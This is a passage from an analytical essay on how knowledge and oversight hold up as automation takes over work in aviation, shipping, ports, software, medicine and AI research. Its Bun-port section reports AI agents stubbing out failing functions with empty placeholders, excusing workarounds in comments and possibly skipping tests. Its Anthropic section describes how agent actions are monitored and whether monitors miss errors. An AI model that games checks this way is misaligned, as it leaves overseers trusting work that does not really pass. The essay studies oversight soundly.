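| Keeps the other pilot alert | Cabin crew, or a device that demands a response | In a separate simulator experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue |

In a 1971 experiment, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was pretending to be incapacitated. A sudden loss of cabin pressure while one pilot is asleep would be even harder to handle. At 35,000 feet people typically stay capable of useful action for 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask.

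The research institutes in the Netherlands and Germany that wrote the report conclude that safety equal to a normal crew's "can currently not be demonstrated". The manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems, so the conclusion reflects missing evidence and doesn't establish that the systems would fail. The international pilots' federation IFALPA goes further and argues that automation cannot compensate for the missing pilot without reducing safety. It also attributes the conclusion to EASA, although the report's disclaimer says that the views are the institutes' own. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030.

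### Moving the second pilot to the ground

NASA started studying single-pilot airliners in 2012, according to Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*. *Enhanced ground support* divides the missing pilot's work three ways. Automation would do much of the monitoring and checking. Ground staff, in a role like that of today's flight dispatchers, would help the pilot assess anything unusual. In the riskiest situations, a pilot on the ground would act as first officer.

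Neville Stanton, a British specialist in how people work with technology, and his colleagues have developed a way to compare such arrangements by drawing three networks. A task network links each task to those that depend on it. A social network links the people and machines that communicate. An information network links the pieces of information the work requires and records who uses each one. The analyst can then delete a person or break a link and see what no longer connects.

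The broken drive shaft shows why three networks are useful. With one pilot gone, the task network still contains every task, but the remaining pilot must divide their attention between flying, diagnosing and talking to the controller. In the information network, "the drive has failed" should be linked to "the cabin may lose pressure", but only a pilot who knows about the link can make it. An analyst who checked only that every task was still assigned to someone would miss both problems.

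The effect of removing a pilot is easy to count in a simplified social network. Suppose each pilot in a crew of two can communicate with the other pilot, the controller, the airline's dispatcher, the cabin crew and the aircraft's systems. A pilot on the ground can reach all of these except the cabin crew.

| Arrangement | Links | Links left if the pilot flying collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots aboard | 9 | 4 |
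| One pilot aboard | 4 | 0 |
| One pilot aboard, one on the ground | 8 | 3 |

If the only pilot aboard becomes too ill to fly, nobody is connected to the controls. A ground pilot restores most of the network, provided that the radio link works. In 2016 Stanton and two colleagues compared four single-pilot designs with a normal crew and concluded that the network formed by a crew split between air and ground could be at least as resilient. However, this measure of resilience counts a link the same whatever information passes along it. A colleague in the next seat can see that a pilot has started to sweat, but one on the ground may receive only the pilot's voice and control inputs.

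### Can a system be aware?

Pilots and engineers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is going on. In the standard account, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, a person has it when they perceive the important things around them, understand what they mean and anticipate what will happen next.

Stanton and his colleagues argued in 2006 that awareness can also belong to a system. Drawing on Hutchins, they proposed that each person or device holds a different part of the relevant information and passes it on when another needs it. In their view, crew members need a compatible but not necessarily identical understanding of the situation. Endsley objected in 2015 that only people have awareness. A display can hold information, she argued, but nobody is aware of it until someone notices and understands it. Stanton's side replied that tests of individuals miss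 what happens between them.

Stanton's and Endsley's positions are closer than this suggests. Endsley's account of teams also lets members know different things, as long as each knows what their job requires. They disagree mainly about whether a device can be aware and where an investigator should look first. On the *Royal Majesty*, the satellite receiver displayed letters indicating that its position was only an estimate. Stanton would look for the broken link between the receiver and the rest of the system. Endsley would say that no one was aware of the problem, and would ask why the officers never noticed the letters.

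Someone planning to remove a crew member can use both Stanton's and Endsley's methods. Stanton's networks can show before anyone flies that a piece of information will no longer reach the person who needs it, but not whether the remaining pilot will take it in. Endsley tests that by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking people what is happening. The Munich researchers relied on self-ratings instead. In the hydraulic failure, the returning captains rated their awareness higher than the first officers rated theirs, though the captains had missed the start of the failure. They may have understood the display quickly, or they may not have known what they had missed.

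### Ships controlled from shore

Between 2012 and 2015, an EU-funded project called MUNIN designed a cargo ship that would cross the ocean without a crew. Operators in a control centre ashore would monitor it, each responsible for up to six ships. Researchers, including Yemao Man at Chalmers University in Sweden, put people with experience at sea in a simulated control centre to find out what operators would need.

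They concluded that copying the bridge's instruments ashore isn't enough. Mariners also rely on what some of them call ship sense. They feel the hull roll, and judge from the vibration how hard the engine is working or whether the water has become shallow. They also hear the wind and can smell smoke. An operator at a desk gets none of this unless an engineer has thought to fit a sensor for it. The master of the *Royal Majesty* ran to the bridge when his ship swerved shortly before it grounded, but a master ashore would not have felt the swerve.

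Cameras and motion sensors could replace some of these signals, and a thermal camera sees better at night than a lookout does. Time is harder to replace. At 15 knots a ship covers 2.5 nautical miles in the 10 minutes that an operator might need to work out what is going on. The operator may also be busy with another ship. If each of six ships needs full attention 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at once is

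1 − 0.95⁶ − (6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.033

which is about 47 minutes a day. These figures are invented, and real trouble is less independent, because one storm can catch several ships. An airline that asked one ground pilot to support several aircraft would face the same sum.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that sets rules for shipping, is writing a code for autonomous ships. Under a timetable its safety committee set in June 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026, after which countries would gather experience with it. A compulsory code is due by July 2030 and would take effect on 1 January 2032. Its working groups have agreed that every such ship must have a human master responsible for it, who need not be aboard. The master would therefore be answerable for an error in the ship's position, whether or not they could have noticed it.

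### Remote operations with AI

Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, apply Hutchins's theory to ports where AI schedules ships and cranes while people supervise from a distance. They did not observe or test any operators, and their port scenarios are illustrations. The evidence comes from earlier research that they cite, which found that automation can overload people with information, leave them unaware of work done out of their sight, and weaken coordination when it doesn't communicate what it intends to do. The rest is a set of proposals for research:

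| Imagined problem | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Several ships arrive at once and the AI reschedules them without consulting anyone | The AI negotiates the schedule with the operators before it acts |
| The AI keeps choosing a crane that used to be reliable, despite recent wear | Operators can inspect and edit what the AI remembers, and it suggests what to forget |
| The port loses contact with its supervisors | The AI takes over for a while, then reports what it did and how certain it was |

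The first proposal has some support from the 1995 experiment, in which people who kept more control over decisions stayed more aware. But the proposal would also give operators more to do just when several ships were waiting. The second proposal would help only if operators knew which memories were out of date, and they may be relying on the AI to tell them.

In the third proposal, the machine covers for absent people, so a port could keep running through a failure that cuts off its supervisors. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which people take over when the machine can't handle a situation. Jacobsen and colleagues rightly treat the supervisors' return as part of the problem, since they come back to decisions they didn't see. A label saying that the AI was uncertain has to reach the person who acts on it, unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s warning, which never reached the chart.

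### Skills that short trials borrow

The pilots in the NASA and Munich simulators had all trained and worked in two-pilot cockpits, so those who coped alone were using knowledge they had gained partly by working with others. A trial lasting a day or two can't show what kind of pilot someone would become after a career spent largely alone.

Suppose a flight takes 12 hours, 10 of them in cruise. If three pilots share it equally and two are always in the cockpit, each spends 8 hours there, always beside a colleague. If two pilots take turns to rest throughout the cruise, each spends 7 hours in the cockpit, but only 2 beside a colleague. A first officer would see far less of how a captain thinks. He might learn something from making more decisions himself, but nobody would be there to correct him.

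Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *The Training of Operators in Single Pilot Operations*, found that researchers had given little attention to training single pilots. The final report for EASA discusses training, but mostly as new procedures that airlines can teach in existing simulators at fairly low cost. Such training would probably prepare a qualified pilot to hand over and take back control, but it leaves out what pilots now learn informally from one another.

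To find out how much that is, researchers would have to follow new pilots for years, some flying mostly in pairs and others often alone, and test both groups on failures they had never practised. Regulators could require such a study while only a few airlines flew with smaller crews and there were still plenty of experienced pilots to fall back on.

The same problem is more acute in shipping. The mariners in the simulated control centre knew what was missing because they had stood on a moving deck. If ships sail without crews, junior officers will not get that experience, and people who have never been to sea will eventually run the control centres.

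## Field evidence from workplaces where AI does much of the work

Software companies have handed more of their work to AI than airlines or shipping companies have, and their tools record nearly every step. At one company, AI tools wrote about 90 percent of the changes to its programs by April 2026. Because programs are written down, the company's knowledge of them might seem safe even if the people who understand them leave.

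### Two programmers and a compiler

Nick Flor and Edwin Hutchins applied distributed cognition to programming in 1991. They recorded two programmers extending an existing program together, and treated the pair and their equipment as one system. Because the programmers had different experience, they could consider more possible solutions together than either could alone. They also shared a memory of abandoned plans, so when an idea failed, either could bring back an earlier one. Sharp and Robinson describe this as the most widely cited use of the theory in software development, but the study covers only one episode.

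An AI agent can do much of what the second programmer did, since it can propose alternatives and its transcript keeps the abandoned plans. But the second programmer also went home knowing why the program had changed, and could explain it to a colleague a year later. Calling the agent a node in the system is accurate but adds only vocabulary. The same is true of much of Jacobsen and colleagues' proposal for ports, because they observed nobody at work. A study that recorded a programmer and an agent working together, and counted how often each noticed that a plan had already failed, would add new evidence.

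The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the real product of programming is the programmers' understanding of their program. AI has led several writers to return to his argument, including Pellon (2026) in *Cognitive Debt*. Naur described a group that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group that wanted to extend it received the code, full documentation and the first group's advice, but proposed patches that ignored the compiler's structure. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's help, Naur found that their additions had made the original structure largely useless.

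Naur said the first group had a theory of the program, by which he meant that they could explain how the program relates to the world it deals with, explain why each part is the way it is, and see how to change the program when demands change. He thought that nobody could acquire these abilities from documents alone. He considered a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if the program still ran.

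He relied on his own experience of a few projects, and companies have kept many programs running long after the people who wrote them left. The three abilities are still useful here because an observer can check whether anyone has them, whereas a program's output shows only that it works today.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can check before someone merges it into the main version.

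The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI use by itself raised each developer's output by about 46 percent, and they attribute the rest of the increase to changes that affected everyone. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile AI reviewers came to cover about 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the totals come out roughly like this, assuming that the shares and the totals cover the same months:

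| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no colleague looked at rose about ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Since AI tools wrote most of the changes, the developer who submitted a change may not have read it closely either, though nobody measured that.

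The company did well on the test of correct output. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these short-term measures miss many defects. The measures are even weaker evidence about error detection, because developers only undo a change after somebody notices that it is wrong. If fewer people look, they may find fewer errors, and the figures would look just as good. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than new features, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

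AI use raised output by about 44 percent in code collections that the company had created since 2022, and by about 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Naur might have predicted this, because much of what a developer needs to know about old code was probably never written down. The newer collections also use more modern technology, which could explain the difference equally well.

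The decline in commented review may harm renewal most, because review spreads knowledge as well as catching defects. A comment can teach the author something, and writing it requires the reviewer to understand the change. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, points to a similar problem with beginners. Most respondents reported more submissions, different expectations about communication, and low-effort submissions from newcomers. Some submitters passed on what their tool had produced. If a newcomer pastes a reviewer's question into a chatbot and sends back the answer, the reviewer has spent time explaining something the newcomer may never learn.

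### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but the agents finished in 11 days at a cost of about $165,000. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of its AI model, Claude.

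Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the translator's reasoning, so that they would not inherit its assumptions. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The agents then fixed about 16,000 Rust compiler errors and kept correcting the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests.

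For most of the 11 days Sumner monitored the agents. He reports several times when they went wrong:

| What the agents did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|
| Overwrote one another's unfinished work | Banned the commands that caused it |
| Replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments to excuse workarounds | Told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a paragraph to justify it |
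| Ran tests that used up the machine's resources | Isolated the tests, though the machine still crashed several times |

The reviewing agents had evidently let some of the workarounds through until he gave them the new rule. Having written the first version of Bun himself, over a year and without AI, he recognised the problem. He also checked that the tests were running and the agents weren't skipping them.

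Sumner couldn't have read all of the agents' final change. It added about 1,009,000 lines, which would take one person about 2,000 hours to read at 500 lines an hour, or roughly a working year. He read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. This kept him more involved than the officers of the *Royal Majesty* were, but for 11 days rather than years.

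The team later found 19 faults that the old version did not have. In one case, the old code performed a necessary step inside a check. The equivalent check in Rust looks almost identical, so a reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would have seen them match. But Rust removes such checks, and anything inside them, from the version that users receive, so the program worked in developers' tests and failed for some users. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used a larger number, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some users' projects exceeded that limit.

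The team fixed all 19, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found Bun's Rust file names inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and takes this as confirmation that the new version is running on millions of devices. Such wide use is good evidence that the port works, but weaker evidence that few faults remain.

Sumner argues that anyone who understood the old code also understands the new code, because the agents kept its structure. This seems right for people who knew the old code. But the team plans to gradually rewrite the new code in a more natural Rust style, so it will look less and less like what they remember. Someone who joins the team next year won't have known the Zig version, and will have to learn from the code, the documents or a colleague.

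### What tests and documents can hold

The port is also a strong argument against Naur. Much of what Bun's developers knew about how it should behave was already in its tests, which make more than a million checks on most platforms. The developers had written the tests in a third language, so the same tests worked equally well on the Rust version. A new programmer or agent who breaks something the tests cover finds out within hours, even if nobody on the team remembers why it matters.

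The agents also recovered knowledge that nobody had put in one place. A program has to release each piece of memory exactly once, when it no longer needs it. In Zig, developers had to remember this everywhere it applied, and when they forgot, Bun leaked memory or crashed. The agents traced how the program used each piece of data and recorded in a table which part was responsible for releasing it. Much of that knowledge went into the Rust code, where the compiler applies it automatically. In one test, Bun's memory use after 2,000 repetitions of the same job fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Hutchins described something similar in the cockpit, where a pilot who has set a speed marker no longer has to remember the number.

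Documents sometimes record why a program is the way it is, though Naur argued that they rarely do. One of Bun's tests feeds the program a file nested 25,000 levels deep and checks that it reports an error. The Rust version uses less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. The test's title includes the words "instead of crashing", so a reader can tell that it was meant to prevent a crash and that the failure was harmless. Without those words, an agent told to make every test pass might have made the program worse to pass it.

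Naur also assumed that the reader of a document was a person with limited time. An AI model can read a large program in minutes, answer questions about it and perhaps reconstruct reasons that nobody wrote down. It can also invent a plausible reason, which is hard to spot for someone who never knew the real one. Written knowledge is therefore best at preserving correct output and catching errors that somebody anticipated. It is less reliable when the demands on a program change, because people then have to decide which old rules still matter.

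### Cognitive debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, has helped to popularise a related term, cognitive debt, for the gap between a changing system and its team's understanding of it. She argues that teams lose their shared understanding silently, usually without software failures that would expose the gap. In a later post, Storey (2026) suggests that shared understanding may become the bottleneck as AI removes other obstacles.

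Her best-known example is a student team she coached. After seven or eight weeks, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. Willison (2026) calls her account the best explanation of the term he has seen. But this is only one team, and student projects also failed in this way before AI.

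Storey separates cognitive debt from intent debt, which builds up when nobody records the goals and reasons behind a program. A small start-up may understand its program well but document nothing, while another project may have excellent documents that its developers no longer understand. Such a project could pass its tests for years, and a new team or an AI agent might even take it over, but its current developers would struggle to judge whether a proposed change was a good idea.

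LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026) claims that nobody is measuring cognitive debt. That is nearly true of companies, but researchers have measured parts of it:

- In the trial of programmers learning an unfamiliar library, those with an AI assistant did worse on a quiz about it afterwards.
- Markus Borg and colleagues had one set of developers, mostly professionals, extend a small application with or without AI. Other developers then changed the results without AI, and found the code written with AI no harder to work on.
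- He and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found that AI assistants weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of ownership.
- Pellon cites a survey of 666 people in which those who relied more on AI scored much lower on critical thinking. The survey compared people at one moment and wasn't about software, so it can't show that AI was the cause.

The first two results are compatible. Code written with AI can be easy for a stranger to take over even if its author learned little from writing it. If that holds for large programs too, losing the original team would matter less than Naur feared, as long as somebody is willing to study the code properly. But Borg and colleagues tested a small application that a newcomer could read from start to finish. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI helped least with the oldest code.

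In *Cognitive debt*, Storey reports that practitioners recognised the problem in their own work. To check for it, a company could pick a few recent changes at random and ask their authors why each part is there and what would break if someone removed it. This would be easier than asking people how they feel, and being able to answer is close to Naur's definition of having the theory.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

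Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can detect suspicious spots in the camera's picture and mark them on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four centres in Poland that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI at the same centres before and after the doctors had got used to it.

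| | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, examined without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, examined with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-percentage-point fall between the first two rows was statistically significant, with an uncertainty range of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The result suggests that recovery had worsened, because if the AI failed, the doctors would have found fewer adenomas than before they had it.

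The study was observational, however, and compared different patients in different months. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the three months after the change (1,382 against 795), so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. As the last row shows, the doctors found fewer adenomas even with AI than they had before it was introduced, although randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at looking whether or not the system was on, but it seems at least as likely that the patients or the workload had changed.

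Three months is also a short time for highly experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when working without AI. If so, regular practice without AI would probably restore most of their performance, though doctors who had trained with AI from the start would have no earlier habit to return to.

### Anthropic's automation index

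Anthropic also uses Claude to develop new models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint there, and the company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − share of the work made faster) + (that share ÷ how many times faster))

Suppose writing code takes 70 percent of a project's time and review takes 30 percent. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project goes 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the project would go at most 3.3 times faster. Beyond that, a company can speed up only by reviewing faster, reviewing less, or giving the reviews to AI.

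In September 2026 Anthropic published what it calls its R&D Automation Index. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The index borrows a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI systems automate each one. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the upper levels:

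| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the work | Direct it closely | More than 90 percent at this level or above |
| 4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction | Supervise | 26 percent |
| 5 | The whole task | Nothing | None |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 is close to moving from doing a job to monitoring it, so the index gives a rough picture of how quickly Anthropic's researchers are taking on a monitoring role. It doesn't measure how well they monitor or how well they understand what Claude produces.

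According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its own work using internal records, including Slack messages. It used its own models to make the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work. No outsider had checked the figures when Anthropic published them. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'.

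An earlier attempt shows why that access matters. In February, Anthropic published a risk report whose research section relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, the way its questions were framed, and people's tendency to answer such surveys inaccurately. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Work records avoid that problem, but somebody still has to check how Claude interprets them.

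Anthropic also described how it monitors the roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one decision in 47,000. There were more than a billion decisions in August, which works out to at least 21,000 blocked that month. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. About 50 of the most serious cases go to people, so a person sees roughly one transcript in every one to two million by this route. Researchers also see some of their own agents' work directly.

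The low number of blocked decisions may mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. The steady number of reversed changes at the software company is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic could find out which is true by planting errors, a method Mitchell and colleagues recommend for checking human overseers.

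## Experiments on groups of AI agents without people

Anthropic's staff still see a little of what its agents do, but researchers have also built groups in which every member is a program. These groups are the extreme case for distributed cognition. *The social organization of distributed cognition* (Hutchins, 1991) discusses some of the earliest, and Hutchins returned to them in *Cognition in the Wild*. His programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, but experiments on both test whether a group can use information that no single member has in full.

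### Hutchins's simulated groups

Hutchins simulated groups of small neural networks to study how the amount of communication in a group affects the conclusions it reaches. Each network has to interpret the same situation. It might, for example, have to decide whether a light at sea belongs to a ship that is approaching or going away.

*Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction* (2020), an excerpt from the book posted on a blog, describes an interpretation as a set of hypotheses that support or exclude one another. For example, "that is a stern light" supports "the ship is going away" and excludes "the ship is approaching". Each hypothesis is a unit in a network and can be more or less active. Units that fit together raise each other's activity, conflicting units lower each other's, and outside evidence raises or lowers the activity of some units. Activity keeps changing until one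 consistent set of hypotheses dominates. By then its units are suppressing the conflicting ones, so later evidence against it has little effect, which Hutchins calls confirmation bias.

Each network also passes the activity of its units to the others, and a setting called persuasiveness controls how strongly this affects them. Without communication, networks tend to reach different interpretations if they start with different leanings or see different evidence. According to another passage from the book, *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), when Hutchins increases persuasiveness, the networks "hurry in groups to the available interpretations" and then respond only a little to new evidence.

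A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Four programs vote on whether a ship is approaching (+1) or going away (−1). It is approaching, but the first glimpse is misleading and counts as −1 for three of the programs and +1 for the fourth. They vote on that evidence, hear one another's votes, and vote again according to whether this score is positive or negative:

score = own evidence + persuasiveness × sum of the other three votes

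Later they all get a clear view, and each program's own evidence becomes +2.

| Persuasiveness | Fourth program's score after hearing the others | Scores after the clear view | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4, so it keeps its view | 1.8 for three, 1.4 for the fourth | Approaching |
| 0.5 | −0.5, so it gives in | 0.5 for all | Approaching |
| 1.0 | −2, so it gives in | −1 for all | Going away |

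At 0.5 the group loses its only dissenter but can still correct itself. At 1.0 it stays wrong, even though every member now has good evidence. If the programs had not communicated until they had the clear view, all four would have voted correctly from the start, and communicating would only have made them more certain. So the harm comes from the programs influencing one another strongly before they have enough evidence.

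Hutchins also tried giving one network the authority to decide. In *Communications’ Role in Hierarchy* (2020), another posted passage, the other networks report to the one in charge but not to each other, so they can explore different interpretations. The one in charge follows the overall weight of their reports and may change its own interpretation. If no reports reach it, the others' work is wasted. Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which a crew member had the correct interpretation but it never reached the person in command.

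These networks leave out a lot. Van Overwalle and Heylighen's *Talking Nets* credits Hutchins with giving each member its own interpretation of the world, but points out that his networks could not learn from experience. They also had one general setting for persuasiveness, so a network could not learn to trust one colleague more than another. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5* explains that the chapter also shows sailors negotiating what their messages mean, which networks that exchange only activity levels can't do.

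In a later model, Gavetti and Warglien (2015, *A Model of Collective Interpretation*) found that groups interpret a situation better as members pay more attention to one another, but beyond some point conformity makes their interpretations worse. The best amount of attention depends on the situation, because members need one another's views more when a situation is new to all of them and are more easily misled when the evidence is ambiguous.

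### Facts that only one member has

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student body president. When each student had read about only some of the best candidate's strengths, most groups chose somebody else, even though their members together had enough information to choose correctly. Psychologists call this distribution of information a hidden profile.

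Suppose three people are choosing between Ana and Ben for a job, and every strength counts equally. All three know four of Ben's strengths and two of Ana's. Each person also knows one strength of Ana's that the others don't. Each of them sees Ben ahead 4 to 3, so Ben would win a vote 3–0. But together they know five of Ana's strengths, so she is the better candidate. If only one of them shares the strength that the others don't know, the other two see a tie and the one who shared it still sees Ben ahead.

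Chance is one reason a group may not hear a fact that only one member knows. If each of three people mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, and a fact only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. People also seem to prefer facts that others can confirm. Van Overwalle and Heylighen describe a 1996 study of medical teams discussing a patient, in which facts only one member had tended to come out late in the discussion. A group that agrees quickly may therefore never hear them. Other research they cite found that people share more of these facts when everyone knows who is the expert on what. Sailors on a Navy ship learned who knew what by working in one another's positions.

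### Hidden profiles for language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark called HiddenBench that gives hidden profiles to groups of language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. In one of its 65 tasks, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people:

| Fact | Who has it |
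|---|---|
| A bridge leads to West City, where the hotels have supplies | All four |
| A tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers | All four |
| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where the school lacks privacy and a mudslide blocks the trails | All four |
| The river is just below the bridge | Agent 1 |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 |
| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Agent 3 |
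| A massive fire blocks the truck | Agent 4 |

The driveway to North Hill is the only way out, because the water will probably flood the bridge and the fire has probably closed the tunnel. But the shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. None of the last four facts is enough on its own to rule out a route. Agent 1 has no reason to think the river will rise, and Agent 2 doesn't know how close the water already is to the bridge.

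Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share of them. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Each agent answered before and after the discussion, and the researchers compared these answers with those of a single agent that had all the facts. They also gave three of the tasks to groups of people.

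| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, the same three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when given all the facts but worse in groups, where it reached about a third of its full-information score and people reached nearly two-thirds of theirs. Three tasks are too few to show that groups of people generally do better than groups of AI agents, and Li and colleagues didn't compare people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell much less in groups.

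The newest models in the HiddenBench study, Gemini 2.5 and variants of GPT-5, date from 2025. Stronger models have come out since, but there seem to be no published HiddenBench results for them. Better reasoning would not necessarily help, because the GPT-5 variants did very well alone with all the facts but did not substantially outperform the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini in groups. *Consilience* (August 2026), a follow-up, still describes the existing methods for groups of agents as only partial solutions.

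### Getting the facts out

Li and colleagues then changed the discussion to find out which part of it was failing. On 18 of the tasks, they got these results:

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection to the favourite, twice, then votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
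| Each agent reveals everything in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them all. They failed because they didn't mention the facts they had or ask what the others had. Revealing everything is easy when each agent has one private fact, but an agent that has read thousands of documents can't repeat them all. The version with two rounds of facts and objections is therefore the more practical remedy. In a separate test, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their score only to 46.7 percent.

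Some of the other results resemble those of Hutchins's simulations. Adding one agent told to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23 to 49 percent, presumably because it kept the group from agreeing too soon, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 89 to 31 percent. Groups of three gained a lot from discussion and groups of seven gained almost nothing, although Li and colleagues tested the larger groups on only five tasks each.

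The scores also depend heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent on the whole benchmark, 89 percent in the groups without dissent and 17 percent in the ordinary discussions of the 18 tasks. The large gains from better discussion are probably real, since they appeared in every model Li and colleagues tried, but the exact percentages may not hold for other tasks.

These groups were much worse at producing correct output than one well-informed agent, so a single model is usually the better choice when it can be given all the facts. A group makes more sense when there is too much information for one model, or when some of it has to stay private.

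### What goes wrong in working systems

Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 and looked at how working multi-agent systems fail. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a version in which experts read the records of five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger version with more than 1,600 records from seven systems, mostly running on models of the GPT-4 generation. Both versions sort the failures into three groups:

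- Poor design, such as unclear roles or no plan for handling errors.
- Poor coordination, such as agents that misunderstand each other or pursue conflicting goals.
- Poor checking of the result. A reviewing agent might confirm that a chess program runs, for example, without checking whether the pieces move legally.

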